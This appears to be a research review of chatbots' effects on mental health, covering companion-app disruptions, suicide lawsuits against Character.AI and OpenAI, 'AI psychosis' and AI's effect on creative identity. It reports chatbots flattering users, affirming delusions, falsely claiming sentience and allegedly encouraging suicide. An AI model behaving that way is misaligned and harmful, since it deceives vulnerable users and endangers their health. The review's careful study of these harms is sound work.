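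Others described withdrawing from other people. One woman said she no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human company first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting. One man's family and friends complained about how much he used chatbots. When another user had nobody to turn to, his chatbot advised him to seek out more people.

These accounts suggest that chatbots can help people practise socialising with other people, but can also make it seem harder. The interviews can't show how common either effect is, or whether the woman would have had more friends without Replika.

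### What happened after 19 changes to companion chatbots

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when companies change or end users' relationships with companion chatbots. It catalogues 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including shutdowns, new models, age limits and message caps. For the 19 disruptions with a clear date and enough discussion, it analyses about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after.

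Their method, an interrupted time series, extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what followed. Suppose 5.0% of a community's posts sound anxious 90 days before an update, and the share rises by 0.01 percentage points a day. At that rate, the share would reach 5.9% on the day of the update. If the actual share is 6.5%, the jump is 0.6 points. Comparing 6.5% with the average for the previous 90 days, about 5.45%, would make the jump look nearly twice as large.

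An interrupted time series can't separate the effects of an update from those of other news on the same day, so Do and colleagues also tracked communities about films, mental health and Alexa, and adjusted for changes in them.

| Language | Immediate change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Odds up 10.1% | 0.3% to 20.6% |
| Stress | Odds up 5.8% | 0.2% to 11.9% |
| Suicidal expression | Odds up 11.5% | −1.2% to 25.3% |
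| Emotional intensity of grief-related words | Up 0.23 SD | −0.13 to 0.58 SD |

If 20 in every 1,000 posts expressed suicidal thoughts, an 11.5% rise in the odds would raise that to about 22. The ranges for suicidal expression and grief include zero, so these increases are less certain. The researchers selected results that were unlikely to have the wrong sign, which is a looser test than excluding zero. Loneliness and depression did not clearly rise on average.

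The jumps were larger when a change took away something people relied on to keep the relationship going, such as a particular model or the ability to role-play. These changes multiplied the odds of suicidal expression by a further 1.46 (range 1.10 to 1.91) compared with milder changes, and the odds of lonely language by a further 1.35. Lonely language also rose more when companies offered no practical help, such as a way to export old conversations. These comparisons use only 19 events, and companies that offer such help may differ in other ways.

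Some of the distress may pass quickly. After the initial jump, stress fell at a rate that would erase the increase in about 15 days, although that estimate is imprecise and the data stop after two weeks. The disruptions in the study were also worse on average than an ordinary software update, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users had lost access altogether or there was evidence that they had reacted badly.

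### Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could access sexual content. After the order, Replika removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning, and chatbots that had flirted with their users began replying "let's change the subject".

De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and stayed unusually common for nearly a month. Posts containing phrases about mental health problems rose from 4 out of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 out of 9,721 (0.65%). The mood of posts did not worsen in the same way on the same dates in 2022, or after a different Replika update in June 2023.

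On 24 March, Replika let people who had joined before February restore their old companions. The posts in the study end before then, so they can't show whether this helped. The researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine that an update had made their companion cold. People expected to mourn less if they could restore the old version (39 out of 100, compared with 51 without that option), but still more than if nothing had changed (8). People are often bad at predicting their feelings, so this is weaker evidence than a study that followed users through a real restoration.

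GPT-4o was a model in ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, but some users considered it a friend or partner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed access to GPT-4o, then restored it for paying users after protests. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. Huiqian Lai's analysis of the online campaign to keep GPT-4o, as described by Do and colleagues, found that people objected both because they relied on the model for tasks and because they considered it an irreplaceable companion. The analysis does not show how many users were distressed or for how long.

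In October 2025, after lawsuits over harm to young users, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats. It first limited these chats to two hours a day, then ended under-18s' access to them in late November. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that some users called the ban "absolute hell", although the researchers considered it much needed.

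Do and colleagues found no clear sign that disruptions affecting children or other vulnerable people caused larger increases in distress, but few of the disruptions they studied affected these groups. The published research on the ban relies mainly on Reddit posts. It doesn't show whether teenagers who lost access slept better, saw more of their friends or moved to another app.

A newer case could affect many more people. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that a Chinese policy banning AI services that lead to emotional dependence took effect in July 2026, and that some users have since described an "emotional void".

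### Who posts, and what the software misses

Most users never write about their companions on Reddit. De Freitas and colleagues analysed posts from 3,784 people, but they report that Replika had about 2.5 million active users. People who join a forum about their companion are probably more attached to it than most users. In a survey, 101 people from these forums rated their relationship with Replika as closer than their relationship with a close friend, but not as close as that with a close relative.

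An update can also change who posts. Suppose 100 people post on a normal day, and five of them are distressed. An update then prompts another 100 to post, including 15 who were already distressed but usually read without posting. The distressed share doubles from 5% to 10%, although nobody feels worse. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same people, but Do and colleagues measured whole communities.

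Both teams used software trained to recognize words and short phrases typical of communities about depression, suicide and similar subjects. It was about 90% accurate in tests, but many of the posts it flags can still be wrongly flagged if the posts it is meant to find are rare. Suppose 20 in 1,000 posts truly express suicidal thoughts, and the software is right about 90% of these posts and 90% of the others. It would flag 18 of the 20, but also 98 of the other 980, so only about one in six flagged posts would truly express suicidal thoughts.

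Comparing posts from before and after an update largely cancels out the errors that word-counting software makes in both periods, but not the errors that arise because the update changes what people write about. Users call the update a death or a lobotomy, and the software may mistake "they killed her" for a sign of suicidal thoughts when it is a complaint about a product.

De Freitas and colleagues checked some of their software's classifications by hand. Of 100 posts it classed as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the loss of the companion. Of 100 posts related to serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's own struggles, but in 32 of those the writers blamed changes to Replika. The software also found more "joyful" posts after the update, but many of them were ironic jokes or fond memories of the old companion.

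The text that the software analyzes leaves out some distress. In the archive that Poonsiriwong and colleagues used, 63% of posts had no usable text, often because users or moderators had removed them. People who were too upset to write, or who had nobody they wanted to tell, don't appear either.

### Losing a companion and having one

These problems make the size of the effect uncertain, but losing a companion almost certainly hurts some people. Users say it does, and posts became more negative within days of a sudden change. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Harvard University's account of a newer study, Boles (2026) also reports that some users grieve after personality updates. Whether having a companion makes people worse off is a separate question.

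The table shows UCLA loneliness scores for three imaginary people.

| Effect of the companion | Before using it | While using it | Just after losing it | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It helped | 50 | 42 | 48 | 50 |
| It harmed | 50 | 58 | 64 | 50 |
| It did neither | 50 | 50 | 56 | 50 |

Suppose three users each score six points higher on a loneliness scale when their companion chatbot disappears. The first has lost a source of comfort. The second had stopped phoning friends and now has neither them nor the chatbot. The third misses a familiar routine. An interrupted time series that starts while all three are using the chatbot would show the same jump for each. To tell them apart, a researcher would also need their scores from before they started using it and from long after they stopped.

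Distress at losing something is a poor guide to whether it was good for someone, since people grieve when a good marriage ends and smokers feel worse for a while after they quit. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had played a prince in a chatbot story, with a female knight who protected him. He was married with children, and he deleted the app after noticing that the story was taking up more and more of his time. He called it a hard decision and felt empty and broken afterwards.

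Losing access to AI doesn't always hurt, either. In the deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely. But unlike Replika users whose chatbot partner suddenly stops responding affectionately, they had volunteered, they knew when the break would end, and most of them used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

The risk of loss is still a drawback of having a companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to shutdown and the lack of a natural end to the relationship as potentially harmful traits. A companion could therefore help someone for two years and still leave them grieving when the company behind it closes. Whether they were better off overall would depend on how much it helped, how long the grief lasted and what companionship they would have found without it.

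## Suicides, delusions and other severe cases

The most serious harms that people blame on chatbots are suicide, self-harm, delusions and mania. They are too rare for most surveys and trials to detect, so the evidence comes from doctors' case reports, chat logs, court filings and companies' own counts of users in distress.

### Delusions and mania

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality and may also hear voices. Mania is a period of abnormally high energy and elated or irritable mood, in which people sleep little and often have grandiose delusions. Journalists use "AI psychosis" for delusions that form or deepen during long conversations with a chatbot, but it isn't a recognised diagnosis.

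Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that this happens when a vulnerable person intensively uses a chatbot that agrees too readily and makes things up. For example, a man who hasn't slept for two nights might ask whether the number plates on his street contain a message. A friend would probably tell him to go to bed, but a sycophantic chatbot might suggest a way to decode the plates, and he would come back with more. Experiments have shown that sycophantic chatbots can affect how people handle a quarrel, but it would be unethical to run an experiment that tried to produce a delusion.

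*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots falsely presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. Many of the 19 came from a support group for such users, and others had already appeared in the news, so the logs can't show how common such conversations are.

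In published cases, doctors have often found possible causes other than the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but it attributes his manic episode to substance use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a cold and a slight fever and hadn't slept for a week, and her doctors looked for a physical illness, which can cause the same symptoms.

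Reverse causation is especially likely with mania. People in a manic state talk a lot, sleep little and may feel they have discovered something important, so they might send a chatbot thousands of messages because they are already ill. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a lawsuit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His diagnosis doesn't count against his claim, because a sycophantic chatbot may do the most harm to people prone to mania.

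The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have built new technology into their delusions for over a century. Someone who would once have suspected the radio may now suspect ChatGPT, which, unlike a radio, can tell him that he is right.

Counts of published cases can be misleading. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* presents a series of cases, but Case 21 is a letter from experts and Case 22 is a review of other research. Patient records are better for counting cases. In Denmark, a team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed their mental health, most commonly by reinforcing delusions. That is about seven in 10,000. Many cases will be missing because staff often don't ask about chatbots.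 In the recorded cases, the patient might have become just as ill without using a chatbot.

### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, held sexualised conversations with it and withdrawn from his ordinary life.

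In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Judges assume the alleged facts are true when deciding whether a case can proceed, so the ruling was not a finding about why Sewell died. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle the case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Character.AI's decision to bar under-18s from open-ended chats, two months before the settlement, was not an admission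 of liability either.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and had systematically isolated him from the people who loved him, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They also alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations.

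OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its formal answer that November, it said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day his parents sued, the company acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards in general could become less reliable in long conversations. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can repeatedly urge someone to seek help and still say something at another time that makes matters worse.

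The Raine case is now one of the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which Judge Ethan Schulman is handling together in San Francisco. The lawyers' motion to combine the cases listed eight, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 cases by 1 December 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the judge in July to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). No court has found that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death.

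The families and OpenAI also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). If ChatGPT is a service, they would have to prove negligence. In either case, they must show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death.

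State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight state attorneys general in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety. These cases will depend more on what OpenAI told its customers than on what caused any one death.

### How many users show signs of distress

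OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what percentage of ChatGPT's users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column applies these percentages to the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI claimed that month.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
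| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users fall into more than one row, so the numbers can't be added up. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* described the 560,000 as people "actively turning to the AI bot for mental health help", but OpenAI counted users who showed possible symptoms, whether or not they had come for help.

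To produce these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, asked outside experts to review them, and looked for matching conversations in ChatGPT's traffic. The company warns that small changes in method can greatly change the results because the conversations are so rare. As with the software that searched Reddit posts for suicidal thoughts, false alarms could make up much of the count. If 500 people in a million really showed signs of psychosis, a system that caught 400 of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else would flag about 700 people, or 0.07%, about 300 of them wrongly.

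Even a perfect count would include people who were unwell before they used ChatGPT, so it would not measure the harm ChatGPT caused. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's 0.15% is a weekly figure, and it would add up to 1.4% over a year if each person who showed signs did so in five or six different weeks. ChatGPT's users may therefore be no more suicidal than anyone else, but the two figures measure different things, so they cannot prove it.

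Signs of attachment are an even weaker measure of harm. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only role-play. They found behaviour relevant to overreliance, such as difficulty disengaging, in 63.2% of the conversations, but observable harm in only 10.5%. The second figure may be too low, because harm that happened outside the chat would often not appear in it.

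OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the rate of replies that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide, 91% of the updated model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77%. The remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI built its new mental health tests around cases its models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. These figures cover only what ChatGPT wrote, and nobody has published what happened to the users afterwards.

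In January 2026, Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported on 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. They judged that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming an unfounded theory. This is a share of conversations rather than people, so it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures.

### Suicides that would happen without AI

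The World Health Organization estimated that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or 8.9 per 100,000 after adjusting for age. If a billion chatbot users had a rate of 9 per 100,000, the expected number of deaths in a year would be

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000.

That is about 250 deaths a day even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. The true number could be much higher or lower, because chatbot users differ from the world's population in age and nationality. For example, suicide rates are highest among old people, who use chatbots less than young adults do.

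Some of those 90,000 people would have told a chatbot how they felt. If just one in 20 had, there would be 4,500 deaths a year with a distressing chat log. Even a few hundred lawsuits are therefore no evidence that chatbots have raised the number of suicides. But if chatbots raised the rate by 1%, another 900 people would die each year, and nobody would notice the increase among the normal variation in national figures.

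### Judging cause in a single case

The details of a case can sometimes show whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death or illness, which base rates can't do. For example, timing can rule out a chatbot as the original cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who was already in treatment for psychosis when he began to spend most evenings with an AI chatbot. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have made him harder to treat. OpenAI's claim about earlier suicidal thoughts in the Raine case is a similar argument, but a weaker one, because someone can have suicidal thoughts for years without acting on them until something changes.

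The content of the chats can be stronger evidence, since few other suspected causes leave a word-for-word record. Investigators can check whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, whether the user's beliefs grew more extreme after its replies, and whether the user did what it suggested. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, died by suicide in April 2026. His family's complaint alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, according to The San Francisco Focal. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says the chats led his son to believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. Lawyers choose the excerpts in a complaint, so a court needs to see the full log. If it confirms that ChatGPT introduced these ideas, that is better evidence of cause than a chatbot's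 failure to challenge a plan the user already had.

There must also be a plausible mechanism that fits the person's case. Olisaeloka and colleagues propose one that requires the chatbot to affirm the user's beliefs, so it would not explain the illness of someone whose chatbot kept disagreeing with them.

Doctors also look at whether symptoms fade when a suspected cause is removed and return when it comes back. In 2025 Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. Her delusions cleared up with hospital treatment and returned three months later. By then she had stopped taking antipsychotic medication and restarted prescription stimulants, and she was still having long chatbot sessions,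 so any of these could have contributed to the relapse.

Evidence about groups could help if it existed. If a certain kind of chatbot use multiplies the risk of suicide by *R*, the share of deaths among those users that the chatbot use accounts for is

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*.

If the risk rises by a quarter, *R* is 1.25 and the share is 20%. The share exceeds 50% only when the risk more than doubles, in which case a typical case probably would not have happened without the chatbot. Nobody has measured *R* for any kind of chatbot use, but courts can decide cases without it. In California, a jury can find that a product was a substantial factor in someone's death even if other causes contributed.

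### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Some people credit chatbots with saving their lives. In 2024 Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford University published a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The students volunteered this without being asked about it directly, so the survey's questions are unlikely to have prompted the answer.

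These reports deserve about as much weight as a family's belief that a chatbot caused a death. The students may be right, since a conversation at a bad moment can give an impulse time to pass. But they can't know what they would have done without Replika, and some might have phoned a friend. The survey had no comparison group and included only people who had kept using the app for at least a month. It took place in 2021, when Replika ran on much older technology.

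If a chatbot had prevented ten suicides and contributed to ten others, a survey of its users could include only the ten people it helped, because the others would be dead. Wrongful death suits would cover only the deaths.

### How severe harm can leave the average unchanged

Randomised trials have found little or no average effect of chatbots on mental health, but they could not have detected a change in suicides. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI had 981 participants. At a rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, researchers would expect one suicide in about 150 such trials. To have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the suicide rate, they would need to follow roughly 260,000 people in each group for a year, and to detect a 10% increase they would need about 18 million in each group.

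Studies of average effects could also miss rare cases of psychosis. If chatbots made one user in 10,000 psychotic, that would be 100,000 people among a billion users. But if each of those people's depression scores rose by three standard deviations (SD), the average across all users would rise by only 0.0003 SD. The emulated trial by Perlis and colleagues could rule out only average harms above about 0.09 SD, which is 300 times as large.

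Harms and benefits can also cancel out in an average. If chatbots contributed to 3,000 suicides a year and prevented another 3,000, the suicide rate would be the same as without them. A company that fixed whatever contributed to the first 3,000, while keeping whatever prevented the others, would still save 3,000 lives a year.

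## How AI use affects people's view of themselves as creative

Researchers who study creativity ask separately how confident people are in their creative ability, whether they see themselves as creative, and whether they feel the work is their own. They usually have other people judge the work. Questionnaires on loneliness and depression can't show these effects, such as whether someone has stopped thinking of herself as a songwriter.

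### Confidence, identity, ownership and quality

Researchers measure creative self-efficacy, or creative confidence, by asking people how much they agree with a few statements. *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration* (McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys, 2024) used items such as "I was good at coming up with ideas for the poem". Other scales cover creative ability in general.

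Creative identity doesn't always go with confidence. A dentist who draws well may be confident in his drawing without seeing creativity as part of who he is, while a struggling novelist may see herself as creative despite having little confidence. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) defines psychological ownership as the feeling that something is "mine", whoever legally owns it. According to *The convergence paradox*, this feeling comes from putting oneself into a piece of work, controlling it and knowing it closely.

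These feelings don't measure the quality of the work. McGuire and colleagues had ten published poets score the poems without knowing who or what had written them. In an experiment on generating ideas, *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) found a correlation of 0.62 between people's sense of ownership of their ideas and their creative self-efficacy. But the quality of the ideas correlated only 0.02 with ownership and 0.10 with self-efficacy.

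Suppose a man has to give a speech at his daughter's wedding. The guests would have rated his own draft five out of ten. Instead, he has a chatbot write the speech from a list of family stories, and the guests rate it eight. But when everyone laughs at the best joke, he knows he didn't think of it, and he feels less like the speech's author.

*Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026) found a similar split among architecture students. Novices seemed to produce better designs with AI, although this came from an exploratory analysis. But general creative self-efficacy fell by 0.54 on the study's scale among students who used AI, relative to the comparison group.

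When people see themselves as less creative after using AI, the reason is probably not usually that their work got worse. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier experiments and found that people with AI did better on creative tasks than people without it, by 0.27 SD. The ideas of people who used AI were also much more alike (0.86 SD less diverse).

### Editing AI's work or writing alongside it

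McGuire and colleagues asked 152 people to write an eight-line poem. One group wrote alone, and another edited a poem that an AI program had written. The rest chose a theme, wrote the opening line and then took turns with the program.

| Average score | Wrote alone | Edited AI's poem | Took turns with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative self-efficacy (1–7) | 4.71 | 3.74 | 4.62 |
| Writer's rating of the poem's creativity (1–40) | 23.3 | 17.0 | 21.2 |
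| Poets' rating of its creativity (1–40) | 15.7 | 12.5 | 14.7 |

People who edited AI writing were about 0.7 standard deviations (SD) less confident than people who wrote alone. Those who took turns writing with AI were almost as confident as those who wrote alone, but with about 50 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.4 SD, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of confidence.

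The program was much weaker than a current chatbot. In an earlier experiment by the same team, the poets gave its unedited poems an average of 9.5 out of 40, compared with 18.2 for poems that people wrote alone. Some editors may have lost confidence because they were trying to improve a bad poem. The researchers argue that greater confidence helped the turn-takers write better poems, but they measured confidence after the writing, so writing a good poem may instead have made people confident.

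In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) ran a similar comparison with ChatGPT. They had 285 students write a 1,000-word story alone and then another with ChatGPT, under one of three sets of rules. One group let ChatGPT do everything and only approved or rejected the results. Another devised the plot and left the drafting and editing to ChatGPT. The third worked with ChatGPT throughout.

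Students who only approved text described feeling "super removed from the content of the story" and expressed less pride in it. Their stories also scored 0.43 points lower for quality, on a seven-point scale, than those of students who worked with ChatGPT throughout. Students who supplied only the plot were about as proud as those who collaborated throughout, which suggests that people can leave much of the writing to AI and still take pride in the result.

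The finding on pride is uncertain. A language model judged the students' pride from essays they wrote afterwards, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for comparing ten themes. The rules were also unusually strict, since students in the approving group could not offer any ideas.

Smaller changes to the software may also help people feel that the work is theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* found that AI suggestions lowered writers' sense of ownership by 0.85 to 1.03 points, and that tailoring the suggestions to the writer's own style restored 0.43. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people can feel more ownership when the software gets them to write longer instructions. Effort may be part of the reason, because people tend to value things more when they have worked on them. For the same reason,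 *Subjective task load and psychological ownership in generative AI collaborative music creation* predicts that people will feel that a whole song produced with one click isn't theirs.

### Authorship in AI-assisted essays

The best-known study of authorship is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The four-month study assigned 54 people to use a language model, a search engine or no tools to write essays in three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which people who had used the model wrote without it and people who had used no tools wrote with the model. People who used the model felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them.

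In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the original study needed about 159 people, and they found inconsistencies in how it reported its results. They also point out that people who felt less ownership of their essays may have been right. If a chatbot wrote half of an essay, "half of it is mine" is an accurate answer rather than a sign of self-doubt. In the first session, the people who wrote without tools were also less satisfied with their essays than the other groups were.

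*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts* describes an experiment in which participants felt little ownership of postcard messages that AI had written in full, but didn't name AI as the author either. Researchers use the term "AI ghostwriter effect" for this difference between what people feel and what they claim.

### Motivation and confidence after AI help ends

*Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with a total of 3,562 participants, who did tasks such as writing Facebook posts, brainstorming and drafting emails. AI improved their work, but the improvement disappeared when they moved on to a task alone. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) reports that their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do something for its own sake,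 fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. They felt more in control, though, once they were working alone.

The boredom may be a brief effect of contrast. Someone who has just watched a chatbot write a post in ten seconds may find it tedious to write the next one themselves, but feel normal about writing by the following morning.

How people use AI matters here too. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment by Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and colleagues with about 270 professionals. Those who copied and pasted AI's text felt nearly 20% less ownership of their work than those who wrote without AI, and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do such work on their own. This loss of confidence remained after a second task, which everyone did without AI. People who used AI to develop their own ideas showed neither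 loss.

Copying and pasting was also more enjoyable at first, with enjoyment and satisfaction up to 29% higher than with manual writing. But after the unaided task, satisfaction was 21% lower than among people who had written manually both times. The experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, which is far too short to establish Penn State's suggestion that the loss of confidence can't easily be undone.

Experiments have found mixed effects of AI use on people's later performance without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost AI help on reading tasks solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 89% for people who never had it. But *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found a benefit among 211 undergraduates who had up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write about it. Students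 with access to AI enjoyed the work 11% more, and the essays they wrote without AI a week later were 0.24 standard deviations better.

One likely reason for the better result is that these students mostly asked ChatGPT to explain things. Students who had it write for them showed no advantage in their later essays, but this group was only 9% of those who used AI, probably fewer than ten people. Both experiments tested understanding, so they provide only indirect evidence about creative work.

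The table shows how little AI use lies behind most of these findings.

| Study | AI use | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire and colleagues | One poem | Straight afterwards |
| Hosanagar and Ahn | One session of up to 105 minutes | Soon afterwards |
| Penn State | One writing task | After the next task, within half an hour |
| Contractor and Reyes | One session of up to 35 minutes | A week later, but of learning and not creative confidence |
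| Kosmyna and colleagues | Three sessions | A fourth session, within four months |

Evidence on longer use comes mainly from interviews with students. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), some software engineering students who came to rely on AI during a course described their work as hollow or empty. Nearly all the programming students in *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) said AI had affected their motivation. One who used it only for troubleshooting said it "takes away my sense of accomplishment". But they didn't describe any change in their values or identity, which suggests that people can enjoy their work less without seeing themselves differently. Neither study can show how the students would have felt about a hard course without AI.

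### How people rate their own past work

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked people to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. The table shows the average ratings from their survey of 250 British adults, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Made alone | Made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling authentic while making it | 6.21 | 4.97 |
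| How far it reflects who they are | 5.43 | 4.15 |
| How creative it is | 5.36 | 4.48 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Guilt | 1.41 | 1.84 |

The gap in motivation disappeared when the researchers adjusted for effort, so people may have been less motivated because the work took less effort. The other gaps in the table could come from how people choose when to use AI. A woman might write a poem for her grandmother's funeral without AI and use AI for a poster advertising a jumble sale. She would feel closer to the poem even if AI had no effect on her. In the British survey, 59 people chose a craft or hobby project as their unaided work, and 25 chose one as their AI-assisted work.

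Carson and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use AI in their three studies, though they call them experiments. In the third, they randomly assigned people to prompts meant to change how much love they felt they had put into their unaided work, but the prompts had no clear effect.

*Do AI tools undermine our sense of creativity?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey in which Angela Faiella and colleagues asked 273 adults about their creative confidence and identity, first in general and then while using AI. People felt considerably less creative with AI, but this doesn't mean that AI had lowered their general opinion of their own creativity. The survey also dates from December 2023, when many people were new to these tools.

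### Professional artists, writers and musicians

Professionals have more of their identity at stake. In a study published in 2025, Angel Hsing-Chi Hwang and colleagues interviewed 19 professional writers, who also tried writing with AI. The writers tended to see authenticity more in the process of writing than in the finished text. They liked tools that imitated their style, but also wanted help that would develop them as writers. According to Carson and colleagues, another recent study found that experts lose more ownership and control than novices when they use AI, probably because it takes over the skills their identity is based on.

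Surveys of creative professionals mostly cover AI's effects on work and income. In a 2024 survey of about 800 members of Britain's Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. In a 2025 University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists, 39% said AI had already reduced their income and 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. About a third used AI, mainly for tasks such as looking up information. In a survey of about 15,000 members of the German and French music rights societies GEMA and SACEM, 35% had used AI in their work and 71% feared it could leave musicians unable to make a living.

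These surveys probably attracted the people who were most worried, and they don't measure creative identity. But they show that AI can harm people who don't use it. An illustrator who loses half her commissions to AI may become demoralised because she can't pay her rent, whether or not she uses AI herself.

### Competing with AI and seeing its work

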